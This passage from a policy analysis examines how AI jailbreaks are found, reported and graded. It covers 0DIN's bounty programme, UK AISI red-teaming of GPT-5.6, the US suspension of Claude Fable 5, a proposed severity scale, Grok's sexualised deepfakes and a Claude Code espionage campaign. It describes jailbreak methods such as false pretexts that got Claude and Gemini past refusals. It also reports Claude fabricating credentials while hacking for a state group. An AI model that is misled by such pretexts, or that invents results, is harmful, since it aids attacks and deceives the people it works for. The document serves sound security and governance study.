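Researchers can also report a jailbreak to 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from many developers. 0DIN pays finders, passes their reports to the developers, and sells early access to the reports.

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 published reports and 790 that only customers can read, so about 90% of the total is unpublished. 0DIN advertises "hundreds of days" of early access, compared with a few months for a traditional software embargo.

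This arrangement solves some of the problems with the developers' own bounties. Researchers can report a jailbreak even if the model's developer doesn't pay for such reports, and one report can cover several models. Customers may be companies that build products on those models and want to protect those products before the developer acts. The subscriptions also give 0DIN income that doesn't come from the developers, who might prefer fewer reports.

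It also creates a conflict of interest. A report is worth more to customers while the jailbreak still works and few others know about it, so 0DIN profits from keeping it unpublished. A long list of working jailbreaks would also be useful to an attacker, who could get it by posing as a customer or stealing it from one. The Shadow Brokers similarly obtained exploits from the NSA's stockpile. This risk depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers and how quickly developers fix the jailbreaks.

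The entries at the top of the public list are all rated low in severity, although several describe ways to get instructions for illegal activities. The hidden entries may be more severe, since 0DIN has good reason to keep the most serious reports private for longer.

### How long UK AISI needs

Bounties rarely reveal how long a successful search took. The UK AI Security Institute often records this for its invited tests, and the results give the best available series across generations of models:

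| System | Time its experts needed for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–2025, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later, biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 2026, cyber misuse | Often within hours, in every round |

The first two figures come from UK AISI's trends report. They differ by a factor of about 40, partly because a public jailbreak still worked on the first system. The institute credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards, such as extra monitoring and faster repairs, and expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

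The times have not kept rising at that rate, but this doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the rows cover different companies and kinds of misuse, and the testers keep improving. Davies, who works on these tests, said that whenever defenders make progress, the institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the experts still need six or seven hours with better methods, an attacker with last year's methods may need much longer. The times also exclude the years the team spent learning how to develop these attacks.

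The time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much between domains as between model generations. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer can therefore correctly announce that a model has become much harder to jailbreak in some domains, while users post jailbreaks for others the same day.

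A safeguard that lasts only hours against experts can still be useful. UK AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Defenders can use that time to prepare, such as by fixing the software that attackers would target. But the delay depends on attackers being slower than the institute at breaking safeguards, and nobody has measured how much slower they are.

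### GPT-5.6

OpenAI worked with UK AISI on GPT-5.6 in several rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. Some of the universal cyber jailbreaks its experts found worked throughout long agentic tasks, including finding software flaws and writing exploits. The jailbreaks also did not seem to lower the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability.

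The institute had much better access than a real attacker would. Like OpenAI's private testers, its staff could watch the safeguards at work. They could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they didn't have to worry about a ban. An outsider would often not know which layer had blocked a request, so would probably need more than a few hours. However, an outsider can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

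OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It reports testing the best one on CyberGym, a set of software security tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and this fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

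The zero applies only to that one attack. UK AISI's testers found other jailbreaks in hours despite all that computing. Böhme and Falk's critics would have expected this of searchers with a different method. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the automated search, because OpenAI doesn't give the order of the tests and the institute had inside information. Still, it is a good reason to spend part of a testing budget on people who work differently.

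Cyber misuse is also harder to detect than biological misuse. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security policy, dates the model's limited preview to 26 June and its public release to 9 July. The four private testing organisations started on 3 June, so they had 23 days before the first outside customers could use the model and 36 days before the general public could.

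OpenAI writes that, before the launch, it had mitigated everything these four organisations found. It doesn't claim the same for UK AISI's findings, and it reports no final round in which the institute's experts attacked the repaired system and failed, so there is little reason to think the repairs covered the whole class of failures.

OpenAI chose testers it had worked with before, on the grounds that they already understood its policies and systems. Software bounties have been found to depend on newcomers, but a new model and new safeguards bring some new failures, so experienced testers don't run out of things to find as quickly as they would with an unchanging program. It makes sense for a developer to use both groups, since returning testers can start at once and newcomers may notice what everybody else has missed.

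Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain unknown by comparing what their testers find. Suppose one group finds 20 jailbreaks, a second finds 10, and five are on both lists. The second group found a quarter of the first group's jailbreaks, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all jailbreaks. The total would then be about 40, of which 15 remain unknown. As with Anderson's planted errors, the estimate would probably be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 tests includes no such comparison.

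### Who gets access first

UK AISI can do these tests before release only if developers let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Its tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, so losing access would matter.

The institute lost access in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Access resumed after 17 days.

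It would be more useful for both the US authorities and the British institute to test the models than for one to replace the other, although US testing may have found some of the same failures, and having several governments test one after another could delay a release. If the reports are right, anyone with an account could search the new models for failures before the institute had its usual access. The institute's experts could presumably have opened ordinary accounts too, but they would not have had the view of the safeguards that helped them find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours.

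## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak and the suspension of a model

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, the first time it had restricted a leading AI model already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, while the public got Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Only those safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

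| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 9–11 June | Amazon researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon notifies Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
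| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### How a phone call led to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers were testing Fable 5 within days of its release. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the researchers found a way to get information from the model that could help in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him.

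According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Jassy's remark may also have been less accidental than it sounds, since Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

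The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the demand came in a call at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

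Officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. It had refused the Pentagon's contract terms for military use of its models and had given more organisations access to Mythos than officials had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Even so, the episode is weak evidence of how the government would treat the same report about a developer it trusted.

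### The dispute over what Amazon had found

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known flaws. By 30 June, it had tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

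Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, and the comparison with weaker models didn't persuade them. Their view is defensible. Amazon's researchers had at most a few days with the model, so they can't have tried everything the technique could do. If it could also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no weaker model can find, testing weaker models on Amazon's examples would not reveal this. Models also identify flaws more easily when given the relevant code, as they were in Aisle's test of small models, and Anthropic doesn't describe how much help it gave the models in its comparison.

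Anthropic responded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The public evidence mostly supports this, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, and Amazon won't discuss what it told officials. Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work fits less well with its later post on Fable 5's safeguards, which lists exploit development among the high-risk tasks the company intends to block. Writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a minor flaw is a mild example, but it seems to qualify.

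The sides also disagreed about what Anthropic should have done while the facts were uncertain. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

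That objection is strong because every leading model has narrow jailbreaks. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published the proof the same month. It implies that nobody could have met the demand as the press described it. But it doesn't show that the remaining jailbreaks are easy to find, and officials could reasonably have asked Anthropic to make finding them harder.

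### Who was first

As far as the public record shows, the defenders won on three of the four dates, and there is no confirmed winner on the other:

| Event | Who and when | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| First found | Amazon's researchers, 9–11 June | Whether an attacker found it earlier and kept quiet |
| First reported | Amazon, to Anthropic, 9–11 June | The exact day |
| First exploited | No confirmed case | Whether a China-linked group used it |
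| First fixed | Anthropic, by shutting the model down on 12 June and adding a classifier by 30 June | When the classifier was ready |

Nolan recounts a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish how the government had reached this suspicion or what evidence it had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. If officials had good evidence, it is odd that they didn't mention it while pressing Anthropic to act, although they may have wanted to protect an intelligence source.

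An attacker could have found the bypass that quickly, especially if it required only the kind of questions defenders ask. Attackers were interested in the model. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that on 10 June, one day after the release, a Russian-speaking user of a criminal forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt. Nobody has verified the claim, and extracting a system prompt proves little because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

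Anthropic is probably best placed to find out whether anyone exploited the bypass. It retains customer data for 30 days, which covers the whole period before the shutdown, but neither of its posts about the suspension mentions a search of those logs. Even a thorough search might not settle the question, because many innocent customers would have made similar requests.

It is also unclear how many defenders found the bypass. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes jailbreaks of Fable 5 to researchers at Amazon and several other companies. Axios reports only that other companies called officials, possibly after hearing about Amazon's find. If several companies had independently found the same bypass within three days, attackers would probably have found it too, but if the companies were only repeating Amazon's warning, their calls are not evidence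 of how easy it was to find.

The shutdown limited the damage an attacker could have done, since Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days. Switching a model off stops every jailbreak of it at once, even if nobody understands the failure yet. A shutdown would not have worked for an open-weight model.

But the suspension also hurt defenders. The public lost Fable 5 for more than 18 days, and Glasswing members lost Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in their own software, even though Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. (The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so members could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview.)

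### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If those answers were more detailed, an attacker could get useful help by trying repeatedly.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the department, which had restricted the model because of the old safeguards. Neither Fortune nor Axios reports that CAISI had tested the bypass before the order.

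The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many, but even a low rate can affect many people. If 100 out of a million coding requests were attempts at misuse, a classifier that blocked 99 of them and 0.1% of the harmless requests would block about 1,000 harmless requests, or about ten for each harmful one.

Fable 5 already had many false alarms by design. Anthropic's classifiers block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The writer of Resilient Cyber encountered this when using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and the service switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

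Requests that the new classifier blocks also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code, so a blocked user might still get what Amazon's researchers got. The new classifier is therefore useful mainly if the technique could have been extended to more dangerous work, which officials feared but Anthropic considered unlikely.

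The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and the repair may fail against a new attack, as the repairs to Go programs did. FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that summer, which is some reassurance, but only against attacks written in advance.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Nobody had an agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's find was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. It is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

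| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that speed up even expert attackers | Results that people can already get from other tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two | It takes many tries and much skill with language models |
| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

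The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some scored examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless textbook example of a common website attack is rated CJS-0.

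If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum rating, which graders may raise, for example if the jailbreak has produced a severe new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous.

The second rule compensates for a weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first may help an expert do something devastating once, while the second is minor on every axis. Both would get the same grade if the level could not be raised.

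Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library, to show how a jailbreak's grade depends on what other tools can do. In one hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreak has a substantial capability gain and a high level. In the other, a jailbroken model does the same thing today, but the gain and the level are both zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

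This makes sense for deciding what a developer should fix, since blocking help that people can get elsewhere protects almost nobody. It also means severity falls over time. If other developers match Mythos within a year, as Anthropic expected, a jailbreak that is critical at release could become informational by then. But one developer's weak safeguards also lower the grades of everyone else's jailbreaks. If one capable model gives dangerous help to anybody who asks, jailbreaking another model to get the same help scores zero, even though the public is in more danger overall.

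The rating of Amazon's bypass depends almost entirely on the capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the gain was zero, the bypass is CJS-0 and the other three axes don't matter. If the technique could have produced flaws that only Mythos can find, the bypass might have rated much higher. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute on 12 June, but both sides would have known which test to run.

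The discoverability axis is the least convincing. A confidential report scores zero, while a technique that is easy to find gets the maximum score, so it isn't clear how to score an easy-to-find technique that a defender has reported confidentially. Amazon's bypass may have been one. The duplicate reports to the Linux kernel show that keeping a finding confidential offers little protection when others are searching in similar ways, so the score should probably depend on how easily someone else could find the technique.

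### Who should do the grading

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how to respond to jailbreaks. A developer is well placed to grade a jailbreak because it can test the technique on its own model, check its logs and start on a fix at once. But it also has an interest in a low grade. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies it covers will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. It would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and Resilient Cyber's writer is involved in that work.

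CNAS proposes that the US government assess reported jailbreaks through a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other developers' models, grade it and choose a response, ranging from fixing the jailbreak to cutting off public access. CNAS would use different axes from the CJS scale, including one for whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. That axis would be a useful addition to the CJS scale, since serious cyberattacks take many steps.

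Testing on several models would have supplied the evidence that was missing in June. But the government has its own interests, and it was in a dispute with Anthropic when it acted. The best arrangement is probably for government testers to reproduce the jailbreak and for a body outside government and industry to maintain the grading criteria. The reasons for each grade would be published once the jailbreak no longer works. This would help only if officials waited for the result, and a careful test takes longer than 90 minutes.

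Experience in software security also suggests that the grade alone is not enough. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected computer does. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, partly for this reason. The danger of a jailbreak similarly depends on what the model has access to. The same technique is far more dangerous on an AI agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot. Software defenders can also estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but this requires records of past attacks, which hardly exist for jailbreaks.

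Developers have continued to work on a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the CJS axes. The Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners, so the Forum's proposal could reach more of the industry. It is still a proposal, and it comes from the companies whose models the scale would cover. At the end of November, Anthropic's page still listed the CJS scale as an early draft.

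### A reporting channel with no secrecy agreement and no pay

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a secrecy agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that finders may publish their work once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic also promised to form a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity.

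The channel covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak still has to apply to a private bounty and accept its secrecy terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks, since the government had just suspended a model over a cyber jailbreak. There is some case for more secrecy about biology, because people's biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software flaws.

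The channel makes jailbreaks easier to report, but it doesn't pay, so it gives nobody a financial reason to start a long and expensive search. It will collect jailbreaks that people find by accident, for a publication, or while testing models for an employer, as Amazon's researchers did, but a bounty is still necessary to get more people searching.

### Whether defenders will report the next jailbreak

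Some of the consequences should encourage reporting. Researchers now have an open channel, and they can cite a published scale if Anthropic rates a find too low. Amazon's report also led Anthropic to produce a new classifier within three weeks, whereas the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI got only an automated reply. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing. Anyone who finds a jailbreak and trusts this promise has less reason to go to officials separately.

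However, someone who finds a failure might now worry about the consequences of reporting it. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to export controls, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Companies that build products on a model are among those most likely to notice its failures, and they also have the most to lose from a sudden suspension. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the order interrupted its own business. Next time, a company in that position may report only the failures it considers serious, and only to the developer.

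Developers may also become more cautious. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage them from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release and had said publicly that people would probably find jailbreaks. The government issued the order anyway, so another developer might conclude that it is safer to reveal less. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would instead avoid crossing the White House. Fear may lead developers to give the government earlier access to models, as Anthropic has since promised to do, but it is less likely to make them disclose failures that only their own staff know about.

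The episode could also encourage companies to report jailbreaks in order to harm competitors. They now know that a call to officials can take a model off the market within about a day, before anyone has published evidence. Nobody has shown that any of the companies that called in June had this motive. Requiring officials to reproduce a jailbreak before acting would make such calls less effective and give honest finders less reason to fear an overreaction.

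Independent researchers are probably more willing to report cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic than they were before June, because they now have a channel for doing so and have lost little. Large companies dealing with the government may well be less willing. The number of reports the new channel receives would be better evidence, as would whether companies like Amazon still use it when their own products depend on the model.

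## Grok's image tool and Claude Code: failures exploited before they were stopped

Amazon reported its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before any confirmed attack. In two earlier cases, people exploited a failure on a large scale before the developer stopped them. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce millions of sexualised images, many of them made from photographs of real women and children. A few months earlier, hackers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies.

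### Eight months of warnings about Grok

Grok has its own account on X, where anyone can write to it and get a public reply. The account could generate images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). By early May, users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed this and told the news site 404 Media, which reported it on 6 May in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025). Newcombe added in Gizmodo that Grok refused to make anyone fully nude but would put them in lingerie or a bikini, and that dozens of users seemed to be asking for such images.

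Grok then began refusing such requests, as Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* describes. In July, xAI replaced the image model with one that better preserved a person's face. In August, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked for an investigation of the new model's "spicy" setting, which produced nude videos. The setting wasn't yet available for uploaded photographs, and the coalition warned that removing this restriction would release a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people).

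xAI had considered the danger too. Its privacy assessment recognised that someone could use Grok to make pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk given the existing safeguards. The assessment didn't consider that a large number of users might do this at once.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds a button to X for editing images, including other people's |
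| 28 December | xAI learns of the sexualised images and starts investigating |
| 31 December | Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful content |
| 8 January | xAI blocks sexualised edits by Grok's account on X and restricts its image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the other versions of Grok |

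### Counting the images

Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated for the *New York Times* that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find those showing women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

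The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images. It used AI assistance to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, according to heise online's *Analyses*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that the Center applied this share to a total of 4.6 million images.

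With a sample that large, sampling error would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The choice of what to count affects the estimate much more. The Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and called their figure conservative. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented to the images.

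The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain because it rests on so few images, but allowing for random error alone, the total would still be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

A third group, AI Forensics, studied Grok images from an earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of these images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. That week was nearly over when Musk posted his picture, so such images were already common before the surge, which made the problem much bigger.

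By the lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many images about every five hours, though an image takes less work to make than a video.

### A known failure that xAI left open

xAI and its sister company X told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately worked around the safeguards by choosing innocent-sounding words. On this account, the users had found something new. There is some truth in it, because the model had changed since May, the editing button was a week old, and the refusals that followed Maiberg's article may have held for a while against the requests people were making then.

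But the requests and the pictures were of the same kind as in May. xAI had seen the failure, responded to it and then released a better image model and an easier way to use it. 404 Media, which had published the first report, also argued in *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) that the episode followed years of similar abuse on the platform. Whatever xAI could have foreseen, it knew about the failure by 28 December, three days before the nine-day surge began, so nearly all of the images that Conger and colleagues counted date from after that.

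It isn't clear that all of this was a failure of the safeguards. X didn't announce until mid-January that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". If such images were allowed before then, many of the images came from a model that was working as its developer intended, and searching for jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented them, because the problem was the decision to allow them.

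In the opening inequality, the defenders' slow step was the fix. It came 11 days after the date xAI gives for its own discovery and 247 days after Maiberg's article. At the average rate, each day of delay in January added 200,000 images of women.

### What the restrictions achieved

The measures of 8 and 14 January reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire had dropped to about 10% by 13–14 January. X told the Canadian regulator that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. Both figures could be right, since X was counting violations it had detected, and its detection tools had improved by then. The regulator complained that X hadn't said what total had been halved.

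Like the repairs to KataGo, the new rules worked best on the examples people had complained about. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported on 22 January that Grok's app and website still made sexual content in private, although xAI told the regulator that it had extended the block to them eight days earlier.

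Removing the existing images was also slow. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, and anyone with the direct address could still open images from deleted posts. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted. In the test it described, other companies' tools blocked the prompts, except for Google's Gemini, which refused one request but fulfilled another. Stronger safeguards than Grok's were evidently possible with the technology of the time.

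### The regulators

India acted before xAI had introduced any restrictions. Its technology ministry alleged serious failures in Grok's safeguards and ordered X to review how the system was built and governed (Fortune, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) followed on 16 January. Ten days later, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform.

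The fullest findings came from Canada's privacy commissioner on 11 June. The commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and that they had released the editing feature without properly assessing the risks. The companies replied that the users who typed the requests were responsible, and X described the incident as evidence that its response procedure worked. The commissioner rejected both arguments and called a delay of more than ten days untimely.

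The commissioner also recommended suspending the image tool until the companies showed that the safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused but accepted the other recommendations, including yearly outside audits. The commissioner considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had described their new safeguards without showing how well they worked.

Britain has been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content without having reached a finding. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it can investigate the platform that carried the images but not the model's developer. Ofcom then announced that its researchers would test Grok on X through accounts set up for the purpose. That is a sensible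 way to check a repair, but it came after the surge had ended.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Claude Code can write programs, run them and act on the results with little supervision, which makes it useful to hackers as well as programmers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on some accounts. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. On 13 November it published a report attributing the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

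The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. It got Claude's help by lying about what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so the hackers had to check its results.

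The ten days are the length of Anthropic's investigation, not of the attack. Anthropic hasn't published the campaign's start date, but the group must have been active for some time before the investigation began, because Anthropic attributes the detection to sustained activity.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report because it left out the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders use to check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold, speculative claims without providing the evidence to verify them. Others doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic described, since hackers have for years had tools that automate much of this work. Anthropic also had to correct a large error in its description of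 the attack's speed, changing "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often several per second".

These are good reasons to doubt the 80% to 90% figure, and outsiders can't check the attribution to China either. But the reasons to doubt that the misuse happened are weaker. A company benefits from a story about how capable its model is, but here the company also admits that its safeguards failed and that this let customers break into some of their targets. Only that admission matters for deciding who found the failure first, and it seems likely to be true.

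### Where attackers get their jailbreaks

The espionage group doesn't seem to have needed an unusual discovery. Lying to a model about why one wants something is an old idea that many people have surely come up with independently. Google's threat intelligence team described a similar case in November 2025. After Gemini refused to help an attacker with links to China, the attacker gave a false reason for the request, got an answer and reused the same excuse for other tasks. The attacker found this way past the safeguards by trial and error, apparently without much effort.

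Less skilled attackers can learn from others. The most worrying example is Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group whose use of AI was the subject of a Cambridge study. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the group is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking so they can fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks for hacking.

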